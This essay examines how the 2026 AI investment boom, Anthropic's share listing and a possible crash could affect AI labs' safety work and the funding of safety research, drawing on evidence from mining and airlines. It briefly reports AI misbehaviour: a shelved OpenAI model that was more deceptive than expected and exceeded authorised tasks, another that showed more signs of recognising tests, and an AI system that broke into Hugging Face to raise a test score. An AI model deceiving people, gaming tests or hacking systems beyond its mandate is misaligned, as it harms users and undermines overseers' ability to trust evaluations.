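Another decision that month points the other way. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A company concerned only with its short-term value would probably have agreed to the military's terms, although the refusal may have pleased staff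 and other customers.

The new policy also offers a test of the competition explanation. By September the media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged that Anthropic was winning the race, and Amodei was calling for slower progress because of the risks. If Karpf was right about the lead and Amodei about the risks, the condition for a delay was nearly met. Yet Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October listing document as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. Anthropic may not have considered itself far enough ahead, since OpenAI's models were strong that autumn. Because "leading" is vague, the condition is easy to avoid, whatever the motive.

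### Anthropic's listing document

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes who controls the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company has five classes of shares.

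| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Together, 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
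| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so public investors cannot replace the directors or force a change of policy, however many shares they buy. In August, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to protect them from outside shareholders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days.

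This protects well against votes but much less against a falling share price. Shareholders can still sell, and a lower price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for computing power. It would also cut the pay of staff who receive shares and make the founders, who control the general vote, poorer.

The trust is the main check on the founders, but it is unclear how strong that check is. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees can only choose directors and give advice, with no authority over strategy or daily management. Under the original design, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a large enough majority of stockholders could check the trust. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees can now overrule it together, and that the trustees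 look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and the fifth seat is empty.

Only three for-profit companies have ever given people charged with protecting the company's mission the power to override investors, according to a Fortune (2026) report on a paper by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter. One was the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose arrangement failed, and another was OpenAI.

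Anthropic's IPO filing contains about 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its success depends on having the best models, and that capabilities may advance "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Nolan adds that Anthropic's models perform a growing share of its safety research, and that their skill at hiding their objectives may make it harder to measure how safe they are.

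These passages describe the tension frankly, but they are poor evidence that investors are causing it. Companies have a legal reason to list every danger, since investors who have been warned will find it harder to sue. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies listings, says that long lists of risks are common. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. A company catering to investors would write such a filing, but so would a company that had always put growth first.

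### OpenAI's shelved model

On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive than expected and had trouble keeping to the tasks users authorised.

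The decision is the best evidence that the pressure of a boom does not always override safety concerns. OpenAI was seeking private money at a valuation of $1.5 trillion that month, when a new model would have been especially useful. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was probably a month or two. If a delay costs 1% of a company's value a month, this one would have cost $15 billion to $30 billion.

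A sceptic could reply that OpenAI was protecting its business, because its agents had already caused a string of embarrassing incidents and companies will not pay for an assistant that exceeds its instructions. Safety and profit may have favoured the same decision. New evidence had also changed minds at OpenAI before. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in the summer after an AI system, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Altman said he had felt that breach "viscerally". Both pauses followed specific bad news, which fits the changed-beliefs explanation better than the other two.

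The successor is harder to judge. OpenAI found that it scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, so passing those tests is less reassuring. No public evidence shows whether the fundraising affected the decision to release it.

### Outside evaluators

In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can remove narrow pieces of confidential information from their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements covering METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can also ask them to delay publication.

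Both companies present this as a way to earn trust. Critics can point out that Anthropic made its announcement 11 days before filing its listing document, when good publicity was valuable. The comparison with banks also overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish.

Hosting a few visiting evaluators costs almost nothing compared with a $45 billion delay, so the arrangement reveals little about what a lab would sacrifice. It could still matter a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies stop racing only if each can see what the other is doing. But they also find that faster detection can backfire, because a company that can quickly confirm a rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. The evaluators' first damaging report will reveal more about the labs' motives than their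 arrival did.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned pause commitment. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

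Anthropic's defence, which Amodei has made for years, is that if careful companies refuse to build powerful AI, less careful companies or authoritarian governments will build it instead. The race model partly supports this argument, because in that model the leader's safety determines the outcome. But a careful company that joins the race also adds a competitor, and may narrow someone else's lead.

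The accusation had little visible effect on investors. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that the share sale had closed and that the banks managing it had used their right to buy 147 million extra shares. That brought the total to 1.127 billion shares, worth $93.5 billion at the offer price. Buyers may have disbelieved the statement, or believed it and expected to profit anyway. Either way, investors did not penalize the company for its alleged lack of safety, which weakens the hope that they will enforce caution.

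### Proposals for industry-wide limits

If competition is the main reason labs do not slow down, they should welcome limits that apply to all of them, and several have said they do. Amodei wrote in September that companies must slow the rate at which models improve, and that commercial incentives can worsen a race to the bottom. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

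On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to manipulate and misses much of what makes models capable.

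Critics see self-interest in Amodei's call for restraint. Karpf notes that he made it while his company was ahead and preparing to sell shares, and argues that the industry should not police itself. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wants, so his rules would drive out smaller rivals. A limit that froze the current ranking would benefit the leader, but in the race model it would also make everyone safer, so self-interest does not show that the policy is bad.

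The details of an agreement could show more clearly than any decision so far whether competition or fear of investors holds a lab back. In a shared delay, a lab would not lose customers to rivals, but its shareholders would still receive their profits later. That wait accounted for 2.4 of the 3 percentage points in the first example. A lab held back only by competition should accept a limit that costs its shareholders that much. A lab that mainly fears its investors would support limits in public and seek loose ones in private. Safety advocates have already called a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress too weak, but no lab has yet had to accept or refuse a binding limit.

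## What do other industries show about money and safety?

Studies of American factories, mines and airlines have found that companies become less careful when they run short of money or when demand for their product surges. An AI boom eases the shortage of money but adds to demand, so it could make AI companies either more or less careful. The best measurement of both effects comes from metal mining, where demand had the larger effect. Researchers disagree about whether a stock market listing makes a company more or less careful. Nobody appears to have tested any of these findings on AI labs.

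### When money is short

Safety spending is easy to cut because it costs money now, while its benefit, fewer accidents, comes slowly. But it is hard to prove that a lack of money causes injuries, since bad managers may both lose money and run dangerous workplaces. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, therefore looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. They matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. For each event, they compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

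| Event | Workplaces affected | Effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax holiday cut the tax on profits brought home from abroad from 35% to 5.25% | Those of companies with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer injuries when cash flow rises |
| Lenders stopped renewing loans in 2007–08 | Those of companies with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% more injuries when cash flow falls |
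| Oil prices swung widely from 2002 to 2009 | Non-oil workplaces of companies that also produced oil | 8.4% fewer injuries when cash flow rises |

A change of one standard deviation is large, about 15% of a company's assets in a year. The tax holiday gave companies much less than that, and injuries fell by about 2.4%. The credit crunch is the weakest of the three comparisons, because injury rates at the indebted companies were already following a different trend. The oil comparison includes only 19 oil-producing companies. But the events affected different companies at different times, so it is hard to think of one flaw that would explain all three results.

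When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain power over how it spends money, and *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety then gets worse.

Airlines show a similar pattern. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) covers 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin (its profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was about 7.4% lower. For a typical airline of the 1980s, that meant a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. It became stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average, which is evidence against good management being the cause of both profits and safety. The link was clearest at small airlines, and the largest showed no clear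 effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may have been less short of money, or that regulators may have watched them more closely.

### When demand is strong

Suppose a mine stops work to train its crew and loses ten tonnes of metal worth $10,000. If the training prevents accidents that would have cost the mine $12,000, it is worth doing. If the price of the metal then rises by half, the lost output is worth $15,000 and the same training costs more than it saves. But the higher price also gives the mine more money for safer equipment, which it can buy without losing much output. So we can't tell from theory alone whether a boom makes the mine more dangerous.

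*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that booms raise injuries in American metal mines. The study used the world prices of 16 metals from 1983 to 2015, which no single American mine could influence. Aluminium, for example, became cheap when Russia sold large amounts of it after the Soviet Union collapsed. A 1% rise in a metal's price led to 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker in the next quarter, and to 0.13% more violations of safety rules. If the same relationship held for larger changes, doubling the price would raise the injury rate by about 11%. Injuries also rose among experienced workers, so new recruits do not fully explain the increase. Prices in later quarters were not related to current injuries, as one would expect if prices were the cause.

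Charles and colleagues then separated the effect of money from the effect of demand. For example, some companies own both gold and silver mines. When the price of silver rises, such a company has more cash to spend on its gold mine, but an hour of lost gold production costs no more than before. A 1% rise in prices at sister mines cut a mine's injury rate by 0.02%, whereas a 1% rise in the mine's own price raised injuries by about 0.12% in the same group of mines. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a company may spend only part of its extra cash on the other mine.

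Injuries can rise in booms even if Cohn and Wardlaw are right that money improves safety, because a boom also raises demand, which usually has the larger effect. The net effect also depends on how much money a mine could already draw on. A 1% price rise raised the injury rate by 0.07% at mines whose owner had no other mines, and by 0.16% at mines belonging to larger groups. The larger groups had less need of the extra cash, so it did less to improve their safety.

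### Pressure from investors

Listed companies also face a deadline every quarter, when they report earnings that investors compare with analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found more injuries at companies that met or just beat the forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. They put the difference at roughly 12% in their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with cuts to spending on things such as training. The difference was smaller where unions were strong, where injuries cost employers more, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

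This study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the ones on mines, since which companies narrowly beat a forecast isn't random. But airlines show a similar pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes research by Madsen on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when profits were close to an airline's target, and each 10% deviation from the target went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. This conflicts with Rose's results, which imply that an airline far below its target should be more dangerous than one that just meets it.

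Chief executives' pay may strengthen the pressure. The American Accounting Association's *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* summarises a study of 1,916 American companies from 2000 to 2018. Companies had 6.7% more workplace violations for each standard deviation increase in how strongly their chief executives' share options rewarded risk. This is a correlation, and it may arise because companies that take more risks choose both these options and chief executives who favour risk.

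In July 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that it would lift some limits on short selling for a randomly chosen third of the companies in a large index, which created the nearest thing to an experiment on share prices. *Capital market frictions and human capital investment* (Bai, Lee and Zhang, 2020) found that injury rates rose significantly at those companies, especially where competition was strong and money was short. *Short-selling pressure and workplace safety* (Qian, Crilly and colleagues, 2023) also found that pressure from short sellers increased injuries.

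These studies tested the fear of a falling share price, not the effect of an inflated one. Taken literally, they suggest that the obstacles to short selling that let a bubble grow also protect safety spending while it lasts, but that is a large conclusion to draw from one trial. Researchers have used the same trial to study many outcomes, so some of the significant results are probably due to chance. *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (2023), which examines how such indirect effects could arise, begins by warning against taking fragile inferences seriously.

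### Does a stock market listing make companies less careful?

Coal mining provides the most detailed evidence that financial pressure affects safety. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) followed individual American mines that passed from private to listed owners. They compared each mine before and after the change, so differences in geology between mines could not explain the results. Output per hour rose by 13% and deaths increased sharply. Violations unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, while those very likely to cause one did not increase. All of these effects occurred in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry explain that outside shareholders find it hard to tell bad luck from bad management, so managers are under the most pressure to raise output when prices fall.

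*Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2025) links the problem to dispersed ownership. When many shareholders each own a small stake, monitoring managers is costly, so companies rely more on performance pay. In coal mining, more dispersed ownership led to 11% more output and 33% more safety violations.

*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite across a wider range of industries. Listed companies had fewer injuries than similar private ones, which the study linked to closer attention from journalists and regulators. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at the listed companies than at the private ones.

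The two results could both be true. Government inspectors must visit every coal mine several times a year whoever owns it, so listing may add pressure for profit without adding much scrutiny. In other industries, it may add both. Gilje and Wittry found some support for this reading: when inspectors' offices moved further away from mines, violations rose only at mines owned by listed companies. If scrutiny explains the difference, the effect of Anthropic's listing will depend on how much outsiders can learn about its safety work, and its regular financial reports may reveal little about that.

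### How far this carries over to AI labs

Most of these studies count injuries to a company's own workers, and the company pays part of the cost through higher wages, lost time and insurance. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate the cost at about $99,000 per injury, though they advise caution about the figure. A lab might pay much less of the cost when its model harms strangers, so strong demand could reduce a lab's care more than a mine's. Evidence on pollution, which also harms outsiders, is consistent with this. Shive and Forster (2020), in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms*, found that independent private companies were less likely to pollute than listed ones.

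The severe accidents that people fear most from AI are also rare, so a lab could cut its precautions for years without any visible harm. The extra violations at coal mines that changed owners were of this kind. Rarity also makes the effect harder to measure. Rose studied nearly 1,000 airline accidents and still obtained only a marginal result. AI has no comparable record, and labs largely choose which incidents to disclose. A careful lab may look worse than a careless one because it reports more, a problem that Rose also raises about airlines' minor incidents.

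Much safety work at AI labs is research, which has no close equivalent in a mine. Final testing resembles the training in the mining example, because each extra week delays sales. Long-term research is more like equipment, because it needs money but need not delay a release. A boom should therefore shorten testing and increase research budgets. Research stops resembling equipment when computing power is scarce, because it then uses chips that could be serving customers.

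Profit made no clear difference to safety at the largest airlines, and mines in larger groups became more dangerous in a boom than standalone mines. The leading AI labs are also no longer short of money after the fundraising of 2026, so more money would probably do little to make them more careful, while demand would still give them a reason to hurry. The comparison between mines and AI labs is loose, and a direct test would be much better evidence.

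### How to test AI labs directly

Such a test could borrow the method of comparing companies affected by a financial event with companies that were not. Suppose final testing takes 40 days at every lab. After one lab lists its shares, its testing takes 30 days, while testing at the other labs takes 35. The five-day drop at the other labs must have another cause, perhaps better testing tools, so the estimated effect of the listing is the remaining five days of the listed lab's ten-day drop.

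Researchers could observe at least four outcomes from outside.

| Outcome | Where to find it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Days between the start of final testing and release | Labs' safety reports and outside testers' reports | Labs also test earlier versions, so a short final test may hide a long process |
| Safety staff as a share of all technical staff | Job advertisements, staff profiles and research papers | Labs can relabel jobs, and AI now does part of the work |
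| Safety commitments weakened or strengthened | Archived copies of labs' policies | Someone must judge which changes matter, ideally without knowing the lab or the date |
| External safety ratings | Published report cards | Grades are rare and coarse, and may reward disclosure more than care |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has published a rating of this kind since December 2024, the AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade the labs. Anthropic received the best grade in both the first edition (C) and the July 2025 edition (C+), while its valuation rose from about $18 billion to $61.5 billion. Two grades for one lab are almost no evidence about cause, and the criteria changed between editions.

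The choice of financial event matters as much as the choice of outcome. Funding rounds often follow a successful model, so a change in testing might be due to the model rather than the money. Market falls start outside the lab. The fall of 5 June 2026 followed strong employment figures. It is more useful than the fall of 5 November, when investors feared tighter control of AI, because the prospect of new rules could by itself change a lab's safety decisions.

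Internet share prices often fell when lock-ups ended, so the end of a lock-up could help researchers isolate overpricing. Lock-ups usually last about six months, so if Anthropic's terms are typical, its main one will end around May 2027. Because the date was fixed in advance, a fall in the share price then would reflect little news about AI itself. To isolate the effect of money, researchers could use changes in Google's advertising income, which affect how much Google DeepMind can spend, much as silver prices affect how much a gold mine can spend if its owner also mines silver.

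OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the obvious comparisons for Anthropic, but they are also its rivals. If Anthropic's listing made it cut testing from 40 days to 30, and OpenAI did the same to keep up, comparing the two would show no effect from the listing. Metal mines do not have this problem, because each is too small to affect the others. Chinese labs may react less to Anthropic's finances, but they are a poorer match because they have different laws and investors.

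The main limit on such a study is the small number of labs. Suppose researchers follow eight labs and one goes public. Even if going public had no effect, that lab would have a one-in-eight chance, or 12.5%, of showing the largest cut in testing. Researchers usually want that chance to be 5% or less, which would take 20 labs. If two of the eight went public, they would show the two largest cuts by chance only one time in 28, or 3.6%. OpenAI going public would therefore add more to the study than years of extra data about Anthropic.

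Even a study of many releases from each lab may miss modest changes in testing time. Suppose final testing averages 40 days but typically varies by 20 days between releases. With ten releases before an event and ten after it, a study would have a good chance of detecting a change only if it were about 25 days or more. To detect a cut of four days, about the size of the effect found in other industries, it would need nearly 400 releases on each side of the event. Researchers should also choose one main outcome and one event in advance. If they tested four outcomes against four events, and the 16 tests were independent, they would have a 56% chance of at least one false positive.

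A study could therefore detect a drastic change, such as every lab that goes public halving its testing time, but it would probably miss a smaller one. Better records would help. For example, METR's staff inside Anthropic could note when each test begins and ends, who shortens it and what reason they give. The notes would be most useful if they began before the next market fall, because people may later remember a more defensible reason for a decision.

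## What would a crash do to safety work and the people who fund it?

A crash in AI shares would hurt safety work inside and outside the labs. Labs that depend on new investment would have less to spend, and many of the donors who fund outside research would lose money at the same time, because their wealth is largely in AI shares. A crash could also make AI less dangerous by reducing the number of competing labs or slowing the growth of computing power. Whether the overall effect on safety is good or bad depends on how deep the crash is and which labs survive it.

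### Why a company in debt may gamble

Suppose a company owes its lenders $80 million and must choose between two plans. The safe plan will leave it with $70 million. The risky plan has an even chance of leaving it with $120 million or nothing.

| Plan | Company's average result | Lenders' average share | Owners' average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $70 million | $70 million | Nothing |
| Risky | $60 million | $40 million | $20 million |

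The owners prefer the risky plan, although it is worth $10 million less overall, because the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. Economists call this risk shifting. The temptation starts well before a company is insolvent. With these two plans, the owners would choose the safe one only if the company owed less than $20 million.

A lab close to bankruptcy could face a choice between testing a model for three more months and releasing it immediately in the hope of winning enough customers to survive. If the release went badly, the owners would lose a company that was nearly worthless anyway. Owners also cannot lose more than their company is worth, so for the owners of a lab worth $1 billion, an accident that costs the public $2 trillion is financially no worse than one that costs it $2 billion.

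The evidence that companies gamble like this is mixed. In 2016 Erik Gilje found that American oil and gas companies drilled fewer risky exploratory wells as their debts rose. Managers may avoid risk because they fear for their jobs, and lenders often restrict what a borrower can do. But Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rose at indebted companies in the credit crunch of 2007–08. So a lab short of money may be more likely to skimp on safety than to make a desperate bet.

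### What the labs have and owe

Anthropic is in a strong financial position. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in cash in October, and going public added at least $81 billion. An amended filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030.

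Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver.

Two simple cases show how much trouble Anthropic could withstand:

1. Suppose revenue stops growing and stays at $67 billion a year. By the end of 2030 Anthropic would have earned about $286 billion. With $212 billion in cash, it could meet its $451.6 billion of commitments and have about $46 billion left, or $11 billion a year, for staff and everything else.
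2. Suppose revenue falls by half. Anthropic would be about $97 billion short before paying any staff, so it would have to raise money or renegotiate.

Amodei has said that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts. That would make the second case very unlikely if the forecasts are sound, but forecasts tend to be wrong in a crash.

These commitments differ from ordinary debt because Anthropic receives computing power in return, but they become a burden if that power loses value. If its market price halved, Anthropic would owe up to $450 billion more than the capacity was worth. That is nearly a third of the company's current value of $1.4 trillion, and its shares would probably have fallen too. It would then resemble the company in the example. Some suppliers, such as Google and Amazon, also own shares, so they would lose on their contracts if a gamble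 failed and gain on their shares if it succeeded. They therefore have less reason than other shareholders to favour a gamble, but most of their shares carry no votes.

OpenAI is more exposed. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027.

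| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, including staff pay in shares | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Computing | $900.9 billion committed up to 2045 | $856 billion planned |
| Latest money raised or sought | At least $81 billion, raised in November | $20 billion, still sought |

The $856 billion comes from a July presentation to investors. In February, OpenAI gave a figure of $600 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The $20 billion that OpenAI is seeking would cover its losses for about five months. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company originally wanted $30 billion, and that one investor said the "air has come out of the bubble".

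OpenAI has raised most of its money by selling shares, so it has few lenders whose money it could gamble with. But it needs investors to keep coming back, which gives it a strong reason to release something impressive before its next funding round, though it did shelve a model in September while it was seeking money. The risk-shifting problem would grow if OpenAI borrowed heavily, which Dina says both companies plan to do.

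### How a crash could lower the danger

A crash might leave fewer labs in the race, which would lower the average chance of disaster in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. But the effect depends on which labs fail. Google DeepMind would probably survive on Google's profits. If the leader ran out of money and two equally matched rivals remained, the race could become more dangerous.

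Less investment would also mean fewer new data centres, giving researchers and governments more time to prepare for each generation of models. But much of this effect would come late, because companies have already ordered the buildings and chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers. If customers left, companies could switch the spare capacity to research at almost no extra cost. They could use it to study risks or to train stronger models, so a fall in demand could speed up progress for a year or two. A glut of cheap chips would also help smaller groups train large models.

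Finally, researchers who lost their jobs could move into safety work, which would be valuable if non-profits and universities could afford to hire them. These employers would need the money during the crash, when their donors would have the least to give.

### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

The last technology downturn gives some idea of how companies treat safety staff when money is short. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and the Nasdaq lost about a third of its value. Technology companies laid off about 165,000 people that year and 264,000 in 2023, according to the tracker Layoffs.fyi.

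Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 left the company with about $13 billion of debt. Within days it laid off about half its 7,500 staff, including nearly all of a team that studied the ethics of its algorithms. By mid-2023 it had 55 engineers working on user safety, down from 279, according to Australia's online safety regulator. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible harms in new products, two months before it laid off 11,000 people.

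In early 2023, Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020 and seven by late 2022. Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people, under 5% of its staff, while investing billions in OpenAI and hurrying to put AI into its products. It kept a separate office that set its rules on responsible AI, and said it was increasing its spending on responsible AI.

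These cases suggest that ethics teams are vulnerable when companies cut costs, but the evidence is weak. Journalists are more likely to report on a team that closes than on one that survives. The teams also worked mostly on fairness and harm to users, whereas the labs' safety researchers study problems that also affect whether a product works. A boom does not protect such teams either. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new group working on the control of superhuman AI. It disbanded the group less than a year later, while its valuation was rising.

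### How much money goes to AI safety

Labs do not usually report their safety spending separately, and people disagree about what counts as safety work. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions reliably can reduce risk, but it also makes a better product.

One way to estimate total spending on AI safety is to count the people working on it. The researcher Stephen McAleese counted, organisation by organisation, about 1,100 people working on it full-time in 2025, including those at labs. If each cost between $300,000 and $1 million a year in pay, overheads and computing, the total would be between $330 million and $1.1 billion. Even the higher figure is about 0.15% of what the four largest builders of data centres plan to spend in 2026.

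Estimates of a single lab's safety spending depend heavily on the assumptions. If one in ten of Anthropic's 5,300 employees works on safety and each costs $1 million a year, the company spends $530 million a year on safety. If one in five does and each costs $3 million because the work needs a lot of computing, it spends $3.2 billion.

Spending by donors is easier to estimate because many of them publish their grants. Those grants total roughly $100 million to $200 million for 2024, a figure that leaves out private gifts and is probably too low for 2026. Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund. Coefficient says it holds "a concentrated share" of donors' funding in the field, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*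 Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

### Donors' fortunes and AI shares

AI companies' founders and staff have promised hundreds of times more than this to charity. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged shares that were worth $112 billion at the price set in November, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund.

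The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, received 26% of the company in October 2025. Later share sales have reduced that percentage, perhaps to about 22%. The table shows what these holdings would be worth if AI shares fell by 78%, as the Nasdaq did after March 2000.

| Holding | Value at recent prices | Value after a 78% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | $25 billion |
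| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | $17 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation, at the $1.25 trillion OpenAI is seeking | $275 billion | $61 billion |
| Total | $462 billion | $102 billion |

Most of this money will not go to AI safety. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) notes that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable. Nobody knows who will receive the donations. The Public Benefit Fund may spend heavily on workers who lose their jobs to AI. The OpenAI Foundation's first commitment was $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's dangers. If the holders give away 5% of the total each year and 2% of that goes to AI safety, the field would receive $462 million a year at recent prices and $102 million after the crash. The lower figure is about what donors were spending in 2024. So the crash would cancel an expected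 increase, but the field might be no poorer than it was two years ago.

A crash could still do a lot of damage if organisations had already hired people because they expected more funding. Some charities are preparing to expand. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mainly funds global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money from other donors. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so a crash before then would reduce how much they could give. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with more shares, which would also lose value.

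Relying on this money would also create a conflict of interest. METR, which now has staff inside Anthropic, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Other organisations that study AI companies accept such money or have no published policy on it. A crash would make these gifts harder to refuse because there would be fewer other donors.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

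A financial collapse has already hit AI safety donors once. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a leading supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. In February 2022 the FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with AI among its main interests. FTX went bankrupt that November, after customers tried to withdraw money that it had secretly misused. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises.

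| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Planned for the first year | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Awarded by 1 September 2022 | $160 million |
| Paid | About $90 million, according to press reports |
| Promised but unpaid | About $70 million, by subtraction |
| Returned by Effective Ventures, a charity that ran several effective altruism projects | $26.8 million |
| Returned by the Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million |
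| Replaced by other donors | No published total |

Fortune (2022) reported the plan and the awards. Effective Ventures gave the bankruptcy estate everything it had received in 2022 from FTX and FTX's foundation, so it lost money it had already counted as its own. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, voluntarily returned its FTX money.

By June 2022, only about $20 million of the fund's first $132 million had gone to AI. If the unpaid grants were divided the same way, AI projects lost about $11 million in promised money. They lost more in the funding they had expected in later years, since the fund had talked of giving up to $1 billion in its first year alone.

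Open Philanthropy invited affected organisations to apply for replacement funding. This included $753,162 to help individuals move to other work. But Open Philanthropy was in difficulty too, because Meta shares, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022. Its available assets fell by half, then recovered to about a quarter below their peak. It paused most new grants for reducing long-term risks while it reconsidered its plans.

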